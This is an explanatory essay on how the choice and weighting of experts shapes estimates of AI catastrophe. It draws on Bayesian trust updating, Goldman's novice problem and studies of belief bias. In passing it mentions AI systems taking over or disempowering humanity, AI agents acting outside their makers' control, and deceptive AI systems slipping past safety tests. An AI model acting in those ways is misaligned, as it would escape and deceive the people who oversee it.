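# Choosing experts on AI catastrophe without assuming the answer

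## Why the choice of experts can decide an estimate of AI catastrophe

An estimate of AI catastrophe is a probability that artificial intelligence will kill everyone or do damage from which humanity never recovers. No such catastrophe has happened, so there is no past frequency to look up, and a government or foundation that wants a number has to ask people for their judgment. Its choice of whom to ask matters a good deal, because people who know the subject well disagree widely.

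In late 2026, experts disagreed widely about the risk of AI catastrophe. In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) asked the AI safety researcher how likely AI systems were to take over or disempower humanity in the coming months. Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training language models on human feedback and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, answered that it looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year", and significantly more if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. Six weeks earlier, Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for the neural-network research behind today's systems, had told a reporter that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

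The two men were answering slightly different questions. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes a Toronto lecture in which Christiano described a takeover as a situation where AI systems run the world and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, which is still short of extinction. That difference explains some of the gap, though probably not most of it. LeCun was equally untroubled by that year's incidents of AI agents acting outside their makers' control, which he attributed to poor oversight and bad system design.

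### From many opinions to one number

A few terms are useful from here on. A person's credence is their degree of belief in a claim, given as a probability. An aggregate is a single probability computed from several people's credences. A person's weight is the share of influence that their credence has on the aggregate, and the aggregator is whoever chooses the people and the weights. The simplest aggregate is a weighted average:

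p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ is the first person's credence, w₁ is that person's weight, and the weights add up to 1. Leaving somebody out is the same as giving them a weight of zero, so an aggregator who takes a plain average still sets the weights by choosing whom to include. For example, including nine people from one camp and one from the other gives the first camp 90% of the weight and the second 10%.

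Suppose there are two groups, one with a credence of 20% in an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and the other with 0.12%. These are the medians that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, recorded for a "concerned" group of domain experts (specialists in AI or in existential risk) and a "skeptical" group that consisted mainly of superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on short-term forecasting questions. Treat each group, for simplicity, as one person who holds its median. With nine tenths of the weight on the concerned group, the aggregate is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 0.12%, or about 18.0%. Other splits give very different answers:

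| Weight on the concerned | Weight on the skeptics | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 18.0% |
| 50% | 50% | 10.1% |
| 10% | 90% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 99% | 0.3% |

The estimate changes from the top row to the bottom row only because the aggregator weights the two groups differently, with no new information about AI. Each ten points of weight shifted from one group to the other changes the estimate by about two percentage points.

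The table also has a lopsidedness that is easy to miss. In an average of this kind large numbers dominate small ones, so a skeptical aggregator who gives the concerned a mere tenth of the weight still ends up at 2.1%, some seventeen times the skeptics' own figure. To get below 1%, the aggregator must hold the concerned group's weight under about 4.5%, which comes close to shutting them out. A concerned aggregator has no such difficulty and can afford to be generous to the other side. (The formula is itself a choice. An evenly weighted geometric mean, the square root of the two figures multiplied together, gives 1.5% where the ordinary average gives 10.1%.)

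### How a view of the risk gets into the weights

People who combine expert estimates usually weight them by judging the experts, for example by asking whether someone has never studied the problem or has something to gain. This becomes a problem when those judgments rest partly on a view about the risk itself.

An aggregator who already thinks the danger is grave might see 0.12% as an error no competent judge would make, and conclude that anyone who gives that figure must be badly informed. Cutting the skeptics' weight to a tenth for this reason produces an estimate of 18%. A skeptical aggregator might instead find the scenarios absurd and decide that the people who devote careers to them are probably driven by ideology or a vested interest. If those people's weight is cut to a tenth, the estimate is 2.1%. Each aggregator can then cite the result as outside support for an opinion that helped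 produce it.

Both kinds of charge appeared in 2026. LeCun told Forlini that many people working in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism, a philosophical movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk. The psychologist Steven Pinker called most of the doom scenarios "preposterous" in Pinker (2026), *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. Pinker (2026), *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, notes that Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, has put the chance of human extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. The reply, Alexander (2026), *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, goes through Pinker's earlier doubts about AI progress across successive generations of models and treats them as a reason to distrust his judgment now.

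A charge of ignorance need not be circular. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) brings one against himself. He describes his former objections as "layer-1 arguments", meaning those that jump to mind when a person first considers the question and that already have standard rejoinders. He reached this verdict by noticing how little he had thought about the subject, without settling on a probability, and he remains too uncertain to urge any particular position on his readers. We can therefore find out that someone is uninformed by looking at what they have read and which replies they know. The charge is circular when it is inferred from the person's low estimate instead.

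In practice it can be hard to tell which version one is using, as an older exchange on the online forum LessWrong shows. One writer there reported mostly listening to people on these matters only after they had shown they could "reason seriously about weird futures". The writer could think of almost nobody who met that standard and put the risk below 10%, with one possible exception. This appears to be a test of skill, followed by an observation about the people who pass it.

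A second writer doubted the observation and listed several careful thinkers whose estimates appeared to be under 10%. He also questioned the test. He had never shown that he could reason about tax policy, because he thought the long-term future was a better use of his time. Someone convinced that tax policy is overwhelmingly important could therefore dismiss his view that other things matter more, on the grounds that he had not shown he could think seriously about taxes. Similarly, if the future will not be weird, or if nobody can do much about it yet, some of the best judges will have had no reason to spend years proving that they can reason about it, and a test that requires such proof will exclude them.

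The second writer, who worked on long-term risks himself, still wanted to give specialists in them more weight than other people, but he objected to giving other people none. The tax example supports this modest conclusion. It does not show that the skeptics are right, or even that the test is a bad one, but it does show that the first writer's observation is weak evidence. We would expect everyone who passes the test to be worried whether the risk was high or worry was simply the main reason people took the test.

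### Why nobody can wait for the answer

Waiting won't settle a dispute over the probability that AI causes human extinction, though it would settle most forecasting disputes. If AI does cause extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If humanity is still around in 2100, scoring them will reveal very little, because nearly all the forecasters expected survival. Someone who gave extinction a 5% chance thought survival nineteen times as likely, so survival would not refute them.

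Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how little the outcome would help. The concerned forecaster's 20% implies a 0.8 probability of survival, and the skeptic's 0.12% implies 0.9988. A judge who began evenly split between the two figures and saw that humanity had survived to 2100 should favor the skeptic's with probability 0.9988 / (0.9988 + 0.8), or about 56%. Had the concerned forecaster said 5%, the judge would end at about 51%. Shorter deadlines hardly help. The period covered by Christiano's one-year figure ends in November 2027. If no takeover has occurred by then, a judge who began evenly split between a 10% forecast and a 1% forecast should favor the 1% forecast with a probability of about 52%.

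Weather forecasters make thousands of forecasts, so anyone can check whether it rained on about one in twenty of the days to which they gave a 5% chance of rain. There is no such series of forecasts for AI catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants revise their answers over several rounds. It found more disagreement about risks such as misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that people did not intend), which have no historical base rates for calibrating estimates.

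People want the estimate so that they can act before a catastrophe happens. Even the essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* grants that by the time concrete evidence of an existential risk appears, "it may be too late". The aggregator therefore has to choose weights before the outcome can show whether they were good.

### Goldman's novice and the two experts

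Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, studied a more general form of this problem. He asked how a layperson could be justified in trusting one of two experts who contradict each other. A scientist can use their own opinions about the subject to judge whether a colleague gets things right, and give the colleague credit accordingly. Goldman calls this direct calibration, a term he borrows from the philosopher Philip Kitcher. Goldman's novice can't use this method, because they have no opinions in the experts' field, or none firm enough to judge the experts by.

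*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply to Goldman, says that when experts conflict, one can try to assess either the issue or the reliability of the people testifying. It calls assessing the issue "extremely unpromising" for a novice, since the experts' training gives them a large advantage. The circular aggregator confuses the two by marking people down for reaching a conclusion that looks silly, which is a judgment about the issue presented as a judgment about the people.

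Goldman names five sources of evidence that a novice could use to judge experts: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other appraisals of expertise, signs of interest or bias, and past track record. Each has problems in the case of AI, though not always the same ones.

A novice comparing experts can seldom justify a conclusion directly from their arguments, because many of the premises will be what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice has no way to check them. The arguments may still justify a conclusion indirectly. If one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves points unanswered, the novice has some reason to think that the first knows the field better. Goldman warns, however, that quickness and polish can be mistaken for knowledge. Pinker had a similar worry in September 2026, when he turned down Alexander's challenge to a public debate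 with an audience vote, saying that such events "select for zingers and gotchas". Alexander conceded that in-person debates are bad for truth-seeking but still wanted one.

Counting heads looks more objective. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. How much do such numbers prove? Goldman's answer turns on a condition. Suppose that expert X believes a hypothesis H, and that expert Y then turns out to believe it too. Y's agreement is additional evidence for H only if

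P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

For Y's agreement with X to count as further evidence, Y must be more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. A disciple who always agrees with a guru fails this condition, because both probabilities equal 1. So does a disciple who agrees 80% of the time regardless of whether the guru is right. A thousand researchers who all took their opinion from the same few books would add almost nothing to the opinions of the people who wrote them, whether that opinion was alarmed or calm. Goldman concludes that a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent of each other. To apply this, however, the aggregator already needs a view of who is reliable, which was the original problem.

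Goldman classes degrees and professional accreditations as appraisals by "meta-experts". He regards them as another form of agreement, since certifiers pass newcomers who have mastered the methods and facts that the certifiers think fundamental. Credentials fail more simply in the AI case, because people who hold the same one disagree. LeCun shared his Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and by Forlini's account he is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned. A two-to-one vote among laureates is weak evidence, and the prize recognized their work on deep learning, not foresight about where it would lead.

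Goldman illustrates the effect of experts' interests with published studies of new cancer drugs. Among those with nonprofit funding, 38% reached unfavorable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company funding. When only one of two experts has a motive to distort the truth, a novice may reasonably trust the other. In the AI debate, a novice can point to such motives on both sides. LeCun runs an AI company, and many safety researchers owe their jobs to the belief that AI is dangerous. Goldman thought a bias shared by a whole field was worse, because the colleagues a novice would ask about the bias also have it.

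The remaining source is track record, which Goldman thought might be the best of all. He gives the example of a statement that a solar eclipse will occur in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Only an astronomer can tell today whether this is true, but on that day anyone there will be able to. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that the rest of us do not, and a novice can see this without learning any astronomy. A novice can't check predictions of AI catastrophe in this way, because the catastrophe will either never happen or happen after everyone has acted. The novice has to use people's records on other questions and guess how far they apply to this one. Pinker's forecasts about language models, for example, are evidence of how well he understands the pace of AI progress, but someone could be wrong about that and still be right that AI will not kill us.

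Goldman called his conclusion about novices in general "decidedly mixed". An aggregator of AI forecasts has less to work with, because the best of his five sources is unavailable, at least in its direct form. To use the others, the aggregator must decide which degrees count, whose opinions count, and which motives count against which experts. Each decision sets a criterion for choosing experts, and that criterion can depend on an answer to the disputed question.

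### Three things "neutral" can mean

People who say that a criterion for choosing experts is not neutral may mean different things. A criterion is neutral in justification if the reasons for it do not depend on any answer to the disputed question. It is neutral in acceptance if both sides would agree to it before learning whom it selects. It is neutral in result if using it does not change the balance of views in the selected group.

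A method of choosing experts can have one of these qualities without the others. Drawing names by lot from a directory of AI researchers is neutral in result, apart from chance, but does nothing to find the better judges among them. An examination on the inner workings of current AI systems would be neutral in acceptance if both sides agreed to it. But the concerned might agree because they believe that anyone who understands these systems will be frightened of them, and the skeptics because they expect understanding to remove the fear. Each side's reason would then rest on its own answer to the question in dispute. Defenders of the standard from the LessWrong exchange can argue, without mentioning the size of the risk, that people who have practiced thinking about a subject tend to think about it better. But many skeptics would reject that standard in advance, because it presupposes that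 the future will be weird enough to need the practice.

A good criterion should be expected to lack neutrality in result, even though that sounds like the fairest of the three. The purpose of choosing experts is to find people who judge the question well, and such people should tend toward the true answer, or at least toward the probability that the evidence supports. Suppose that a hundred candidates split evenly between the concerned and the skeptics, and that one camp, nobody knows which, is about right. If a test of judgment passes 80% of that camp and 40% of the other, it selects forty people from the camp that is right and twenty from the camp that is wrong. The balance shifts from even to two to one because the test works. A test guaranteed to preserve the balance would have to pass both camps at the same rate, so it could not favor the people who are right.

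Goldman gives a plainer example in his discussion of headcounts. Even if scientific creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he would not tell a novice to side with the creationists, because he thinks they are less independent of their opinion leaders. Giving their numbers less weight for that reason shifts the balance heavily toward evolution, and few biologists would consider that a flaw in the method.

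So a skeptic who finds that a criterion selects mostly worried people has not yet shown that it is flawed, and neither has a concerned observer who finds that it selects mostly skeptics. The shift does not show that the criterion is sound either. A test that passed 80% of the concerned and 40% of the skeptics only because the concerned had written the questions would produce the same two-to-one panel as a test of real judgment. The aggregator cannot tell the two tests apart by looking at the panel's composition, and the outcome will not be known in time to help, so the aggregator has to examine the reasons for using the test.

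## How a prior view of the risk changes judgments of reliability

People often trust a source less because it has told them something hard to believe, and they are often right to. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, give the example of an email from a work acquaintance asking for money, a request so improbable that a sensible reader suspects a scam. An aggregator can likewise trust someone less for giving a startling estimate of AI risk. Bayes' rule shows how far this reasoning can go before it becomes circular.

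### Why an unexpected report lowers trust

Suppose an aggregator consults someone who is either reliable or a guesser. A reliable expert gives the right answer 90% of the time and a guesser 50%, and the aggregator thinks the two equally likely. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the risk be either high or low. The expert says that it is high. By Bayes' rule,

P(reliable | says high) = P(says high | reliable) × P(reliable) / P(says high)

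The chance that a reliable expert would say "high" depends on the aggregator's prior probability that the risk is high. Suppose a skeptical aggregator's prior is 0.1, and a reliable expert is right with probability 0.9. The expert could say "high" by being right about a high risk (0.1 × 0.9) or wrong about a low one (0.9 × 0.1), for a total probability of 0.18. A guesser would say it with probability 0.5. If the aggregator initially gave the expert a 0.5 probability of being reliable, hearing "high" should lower it to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.25), or about 0.26. For a concerned aggregator with a prior of 0.9, a reliable expert would say "high" with probability 0.82, so the same answer raises the probability that the expert is reliable from 0.5 to about 0.62.

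It may help to imagine the consultation happening 1,000 times and to count the cases in which the expert says "high":

| Cases in which the expert says "high" | Skeptical aggregator | Concerned aggregator |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable expert, risk high | 45 | 405 |
| Reliable expert, risk low | 45 | 5 |
| Guesser, risk high | 25 | 225 |
| Guesser, risk low | 225 | 25 |
| Total | 340 | 660 |

The expert is reliable in 90 of the skeptical aggregator's 340 cases and in 410 of the concerned aggregator's 660. So after hearing the same sentence from the same stranger, the skeptical aggregator thinks the stranger is probably guessing and the concerned one thinks the stranger probably knows the subject, though neither has made a mistake. Noor and Yang derive the general rule that trust in a source rises if and only if its report was more likely assuming the source is what it claims to be than assuming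 it isn't. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) found that ordinary people also revised their opinion of a source according to how expected its claim was.

The aggregator's trust in an expert depends a good deal on what the aggregator thinks an unreliable expert would say. In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann model an unreliable source as a randomizer, who asserts the claim with some fixed probability whether or not it is true. The guesser above is a randomizer with that probability set at 0.5. If it is 1 instead, the unreliable expert would announce a high risk whatever the facts, which is roughly what LeCun suggested about AI safety researchers with an agenda. The skeptical aggregator's trust then falls to 0.15. But if people who know nothing about AI would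 call the risk high only 5% of the time, the same surprising report raises the skeptical aggregator's trust to 0.78, because uninformed people would rarely make it.

An implausible claim therefore counts against a source only if an unreliable source was more likely than a reliable one to make it. Anyone who marks down concerned people or skeptics for holding a view that seems implausible needs to explain why uninformed or biased people would end up with that view.

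### Why the report is equally strong evidence for both

The skeptical aggregator's loss of trust in the expert does not mean they should give this particular report less weight than the concerned aggregator does.

The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, the probability of getting the evidence if a claim is true divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. If the risk is high, the expert says "high" with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. If the risk is low, the probability is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3. The ratio is 0.7 / 0.3, or 2.33, and doesn't depend on either aggregator's opinion of the risk. Both should multiply their odds by 2.33, which raises the skeptical aggregator's probability of high risk from 0.10 to 0.21 and the concerned one's from 0.90 to 0.95.

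The table of cases gives the same answers, since the risk is high in 70 of the skeptical aggregator's 340 cases and in 630 of the concerned aggregator's 660. The same count gives each aggregator's new opinions of the expert and the risk, so the result already includes the loss of trust. Noor and Yang show this by writing the new credence as an average of what one would believe if the source were reliable and what one would believe if it were not, weighted by the revised trust. The skeptical aggregator would move to 0.5 if certain that the expert was reliable, and stay at 0.1 if certain that the expert was guessing. With a revised trust of 0.265, the average is 0.265 × 0.5 + 0.735 × 0.1 = 0.206, which rounds to the same 0.21 as before.

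The error comes from treating the revised trust as something the aggregator knew before hearing the report. The skeptical aggregator, who thinks, "This person is probably a guesser, so I'll discount what they said," calculates the likelihood ratio with 0.26 instead of 0.5, which lowers it to 1.54. The concerned aggregator makes the same mistake with 0.62, which raises the ratio to 2.98.

| | Skeptical aggregator | Concerned aggregator |
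|---|---|---|
| Credence before the report | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Correct likelihood ratio | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Correct credence afterwards | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| Likelihood ratio with revised trust put back in | 1.54 | 2.98 |
| Mistaken credence afterwards | 0.15 | 0.96 |

Each aggregator has used their opinion of the risk twice, first as the starting point and then to judge the expert's reliability, which determines how much weight they give to evidence against that opinion. The resulting error is modest after one report but grows with each further report. If three experts of this kind independently say "high", the skeptical aggregator should end up at 0.59 and believe that the risk is probably high. An aggregator who repeats the error at every step reaches only 0.33 and still believes that the risk is probably low.

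Hsiaw and Cheng (2016), in *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*, call this mistake pre-screening. A pre-screener first uses an expert's statements to judge how credible the expert is, then uses the same statements, weighted by that judgment, to form a view of the subject. Hsiaw and Cheng argue that this explains why disputes over climate change, medicine and economics are so often also disputes about who is credible. In their model, people who start with the same opinions, receive the same information and make the same mistake can still disagree because they met the experts in a different order.

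The order in which a pre-screener hears reports affects the result. Using the numbers above, suppose two aggregators start at 0.5, and one expert says "high" and another "low". The two reports are equally strong, so they should cancel and leave both aggregators at 0.5. A pre-screener who hears "high" first moves to 0.70, finds the second expert's "low" a little surprising, rates that expert as less reliable, and finishes at 0.54. A pre-screener who hears "low" first finishes at 0.46. Many people first learn about AI risk from one persuasive book or one scornful column, and a pre-screener would judge later authors partly by how far they agree with it.

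### What an aggregator may carry over to later reports

After the first report, each aggregator can legitimately use their revised trust in the expert to weigh the next one. Suppose the same expert now answers a separate question, such as whether a proposed safety test would miss a deceptive AI system. Both aggregators consider yes and no equally likely, and think the answer is unconnected to the overall risk. The expert says the test would miss it. The skeptical aggregator, who thinks the expert is reliable with probability 0.26, raises their probability that the test would miss it from 0.50 to 0.61. The concerned aggregator, who thinks the expert is reliable with probability 0.62, raises theirs from 0.50 to 0.75. Both are right to give the same answer different weights, because each is using evidence about the expert from an earlier statement.

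With two experts, the aggregators can move in opposite directions after hearing the same testimony. Suppose one expert has called the risk high and another has called it low. The first then says the safety test would miss the deceptive system, and the second says the test would catch it. Because of the experts' earlier claims about the risk, the skeptical aggregator trusts the second expert more, and the concerned aggregator trusts the first more. After accounting for the combinations of reliable experts and guessers, the skeptical aggregator lowers their credence that the test would fail from 0.50 to 0.34, while the concerned aggregator raises theirs from 0.50 to 0.66.

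This matters for anyone who builds up a list of trusted advisers over several years. The aggregator may have chosen each adviser through sound inferences from their earlier statements, without double counting. But the aggregator's original opinion of the risk still affects whom they trust on questions that seem unrelated to it. An aggregator who then presents the advisers' answers as independent support for that opinion is repeating the mistake from the previous section, though less directly.

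Evidence about an expert from elsewhere has a different effect. Suppose someone runs the safety test and the single expert in the first example turns out to be right. Both aggregators should trust the expert more, and this time they can also give more weight to the original report about the risk. The report's likelihood ratio rises from 2.33 to 3.12 for both aggregators, because the new evidence came from the test and did not depend on anyone's view of the risk. The skeptical aggregator's credence in a high risk rises from 0.21 to 0.26. Even if both aggregators became certain that the expert was reliable, the skeptical aggregator's credence would rise only to 0.50, and the other's to 0.99.

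Rewarding experts for agreement also affects what people tell an aggregator. In the example, anyone who tells the skeptical aggregator that the risk is low raises their standing to 0.62. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Horner and Onuchic, 2026) models a judge who faces an expert and a quack without knowing which is which. The quack imitates the expert's way of speaking and sometimes panders to what the judge already believes. Judges with less precise information of their own are less likely to spot the expert, even though they most need help in choosing.

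### Models in which the disagreement lasts

The example crudely divides experts into two kinds. The philosopher Erik Olsson uses a finer model in his computer simulations of people who exchange messages in a network. Each person spreads their credence over every degree of reliability that a source might have, from always right to always wrong, and each message changes both their belief and their trust. A guesser's claims provide no evidence, but if someone believes a source is worse than a guesser, they treat its claims as evidence for the opposite. In such a model, a skeptic who hears enough warnings from a source they distrust can become less worried with each new one.

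In *Formal models of source reliability*, Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) compared Olsson's model with Bovens and Hartmann's, both conceptually and by simulation. They found surprising similarities in how the two behave, and some important differences. Both models are meant to show how one ought to reason, so an aggregator who wants to judge experts by a Bayesian method has to choose a version first.

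*Scientific Polarization* (2017) uses a blunter rule, which it explains with two scientists called Jill and Ian. Jill judges Ian's reliability by how far his beliefs are from her own, reasoning that her beliefs are her best guide to whether he has been getting things right. As the distance grows, she gives his data less weight, and past a certain point she ignores them. In a harsher variant, past that point she treats them as evidence against what they appear to support. Jill's rule is understandable in someone who cares about the truth and has no better way of checking a colleague. But it leads her to stop listening to the people whose data could correct her most. This is one way that well-meaning people can end up in what Begby, in *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers*, describes as collectively harmful echo chambers.

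*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) showed that two people with opposing views can see the same evidence and both become more confident without either reasoning badly. Psychologists had often taken such polarization as a sign of bad reasoning. The paper used networks to represent how evidence can bear on a hypothesis through people's other beliefs. It then worked out when ideal reasoners with opposing opinions should both become more confident, when both should become less confident, and when only one should become more confident. The two aggregators who disagreed over the safety test fit this pattern, because they held different beliefs about the experts. In simulations, the earlier *Bayesian Belief Polarization* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2009) found polarization to be fairly common among the models it considered.

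Too little trust can entrench people in their views without any double counting. Noor and Yang consider an agent who updates correctly but gives some credence to the possibility that a perfectly good source is worse than it claims to be. They prove that, under certain conditions, such an agent's strong opinions will on average get stronger. To see why, suppose the skeptical aggregator from the example asks about 1,000 separate risks, of which 100 are high. Every expert is reliable, but the aggregator thinks each is as likely to be guessing as reliable. The experts say "high" 180 times, and each time the aggregator's estimate rises to 0.21. They say "low" 820 times, and each time it falls to 0.05. The average estimate is about 0.07, below the correct figure of 0.10 that the aggregator started with. If the aggregator had known the experts were reliable, the average would have stayed at 0.10.

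The aggregator could not have predicted this drift, because they believed half the experts were guessing. *Rational Polarization* points out that standard Bayesian reasoning requires a person's present opinion to match their best estimate of their future rational opinion. A skeptic who can predict that another year of reading will leave them more skeptical should therefore be more skeptical already, or should doubt that they will read fairly. (*Rational Polarization* itself rejects the standard assumptions and defends some predictable polarization as rational.) Aggregators can use this standard requirement to check themselves. If they know before opening a new report on AI risk that it will confirm their opinion of the people who wrote it, they are probably not learning about those people from the report.

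How much this reduces accuracy depends on the circumstances. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, simulated agents who reason perfectly except that they don't know how good their evidence is. They compared strategies for estimating its quality, including outcome-based updating, which scores a source against what turned out to be true, and expectation-based updating, which scores it against what the agent already believes. Misjudging the evidence sometimes did no lasting harm, and in other conditions no strategy helped. The worked example is a mild case of the first result, since a fourth concurring expert would bring even the pre-screening skeptic just past 0.5. But the central claim about AI catastrophe has no outcomes to score experts against, so an aggregator who judges them by that claim can only use expectations.

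### Experiments on agreement and perceived expertise

In practice, people appear to judge experts largely by their conclusions. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Dan Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman had about 1,500 American adults imagine that a friend was making up their mind about a disputed risk and planned to read a book by a particular scientist. Participants saw the scientist's photograph and a résumé listing degrees and posts at leading universities and membership of the National Academy of Sciences, then read an excerpt from the book. The researchers randomly varied whether the excerpt presented the risk as high or low. The topics were climate change, nuclear waste disposal, and laws that let people carry concealed handguns.

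Participants then said whether they thought the scientist was a "trustworthy and knowledgeable expert". When he called climate change a serious, human-caused danger, 88% of participants with egalitarian and communitarian values agreed that he was. Only 23% of those with hierarchical and individualist values agreed, though they had seen the same résumé. When the excerpt played down the danger, the hierarchical individualists were more willing than the egalitarian communitarians to call him an expert.

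The experiment sorted people by their values, not by their prior beliefs about each risk, so it tests the effect of shared conclusions somewhat indirectly. A bigger problem with reading the result as proof of bias is that Bayes' rule predicts a gap in the same direction, though probably not one this wide. A résumé that strong should make an aggregator confident in the author before they open the book. If both aggregators in the worked example had begun 90% sure that the expert was reliable, hearing "high" would have lowered the skeptical aggregator's trust only to 76% and raised the concerned aggregator's to 94%. Both would still have called the author an expert. The comparison is rough, because the share of people who say yes is not a credence, and some participants may have suspected the author of slanting the evidence rather than guessing.

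Later work also suggests that agreement can matter more than credentials. The UCI School of Social Ecology describes an experiment that varied a researcher's qualifications and stated view on abortion. Agreement on abortion affected trust more than twice as much as credentials did. Participants trusted a mechanical engineer who shared their view as much as a medical doctor whose view they didn't know, and the bias was equally strong on both sides of the debate.

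Scientific training doesn't remove the tendency. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, tested how scientists judge research reports in two studies. According to *Effect of Belief Bias on the Development of Undergraduate Students’ Reasoning*, the graduate students in the first study gave higher ratings to reports whose conclusions they agreed with. Koehler concluded that scientists tend to assume a study was done properly when they like the result and become skeptical when they don't.

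His second study used the dispute between parapsychologists and skeptics about the paranormal, which somewhat resembles the one over AI. A blog post, *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), gives the details. Koehler sent questionnaires to 195 parapsychologists and 131 skeptics, and 38% and 30% replied, or roughly 74 and 39 people. Each evaluated an invented experiment on extrasensory perception. Koehler varied whether the result was positive or negative and whether the methods were good or bad, for instance in how the experiment randomized its trials and whether the judges were blind. Both camps rated the experiment more favorably when its result matched their beliefs. This tendency was somewhat stronger among the skeptics, but the difference was only marginally significant and few people replied, so it is weak evidence that the camps really differ.

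Other studies have found the same pattern:

- *Publication Prejudices* asked 75 journal reviewers to referee manuscripts that described identical procedures but reported different results. The reviewers were strongly biased against results that contradicted their theoretical perspective.
- *I Am Right, You Are Wrong* asked people who did and didn't believe that violent video games have harmful effects to rate two studies. Believers gave the study that found an effect an average of 4.71 for quality and the study that found none 3.21. Skeptics gave them 3.36 and 4.15.
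- Doebel and Hassani (2023), in *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations*, found that beliefs about a hypothesis influenced ratings of invented findings, particularly among the psychological scientists.

None of these results shows whether the raters were unreasonable. A skeptic who thinks extrasensory perception is almost impossible has good reason to suspect a hidden flaw in an experiment that seems to show it, even if the methods as described are faultless. To detect bias, a study must be designed so that biased raters would give different ratings from raters making this legitimate inference.

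*Of preferences and priors* reports four such studies, with a total of 4,010 participants. Some participants rated the quality of politically relevant research before they knew its result, and their ratings served as a benchmark for those of participants who already knew it. The researchers also separated what participants believed from what they wanted to be true, and found that each shifted the ratings independently. The effect of prior belief might be defensible on Bayesian grounds, but the effect of preference is not, because wanting a study to be right is not evidence that it is.

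*The Fake News Effect* (2020) used a different design, which removes the element of surprise. Participants first gave a median guess on a factual question, meaning a figure they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message, from a source that might be true or false, saying that the answer was higher or lower than their guess. Because they considered both messages equally likely, neither should have changed their trust in the source. Yet they trusted messages that favored their political party more than messages that went against it, and they changed their guesses accordingly. Once the analysis controlled for trust in the source, the party slant of the message had no further detectable effect on their guesses, so their politics had affected their beliefs about the facts through their trust in the source.

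An aggregator can avoid double counting by rating experts blind, which means deciding how much a person's estimate will count before reading it. The estimate then can't affect the weight it gets. In the worked example, either aggregator could have written down the correct likelihood ratio, 2.33, before the expert spoke. Blind rating is harder for AI catastrophe than for a manuscript with the results removed, because the best-known people in the debate have already made their views public. Anyone who knows enough about Christiano and LeCun to judge their expertise probably also knows which of them is worried.

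## The case for judging experts by their reasoning about the risk

Blind rating discards useful information when the aggregator has read the arguments. Goldman's novice has no opinions firm enough to judge experts by, but someone who combines estimates of AI risk may have studied the subject for years. Suppose this person notices that one expert's low estimate rests on a claim about language models that newer systems have shown to be false, or that another's high estimate depends on a step nobody has defended. Rating both experts by their résumés alone would ignore what may be the most relevant thing the aggregator knows about them.

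### The right-reasons view

The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005), considers two people who know the same evidence and are equally intelligent, thoughtful and free from bias. One believes a claim and the other denies it. The usual argument for compromise is that their positions are symmetrical, since neither can point to an advantage over the other. Kelly replies that the positions were symmetrical only until the two people judged the evidence. If one of them then misjudged it, that is a highly relevant difference between them. The person who judged it correctly can still think the other equally capable in general, just as two chess players of equal skill don't always draw.

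Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, calls this the right-reasons view. He distinguishes it from the view that people may favor their own assessment simply because it is theirs. On the right-reasons view, an assessment earns extra weight only by being right. (Elga rejects both views, partly because either could let someone conclude that they were the better judge merely from a run of disagreements.)

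Kelly also argues that the balance of opinion on a question can be an accident. His example is Newcomb's Problem, a puzzle about rational choice that has long divided philosophers into "one-boxers" and "two-boxers". He imagines a world with the same arguments in which everyone who has studied the puzzle happens to be a one-boxer. A student there who has worked through all the arguments has no better reason to be a one-boxer than a student in our world, because she can see that intelligent people might easily have gone the other way. Opinion about AI risk may be similarly accidental, since it depends partly on who found the subject interesting and who could get paid to work on it. An aggregator who can assess the arguments directly has less need to rely on the balance of opinion.

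### Right and Wrong

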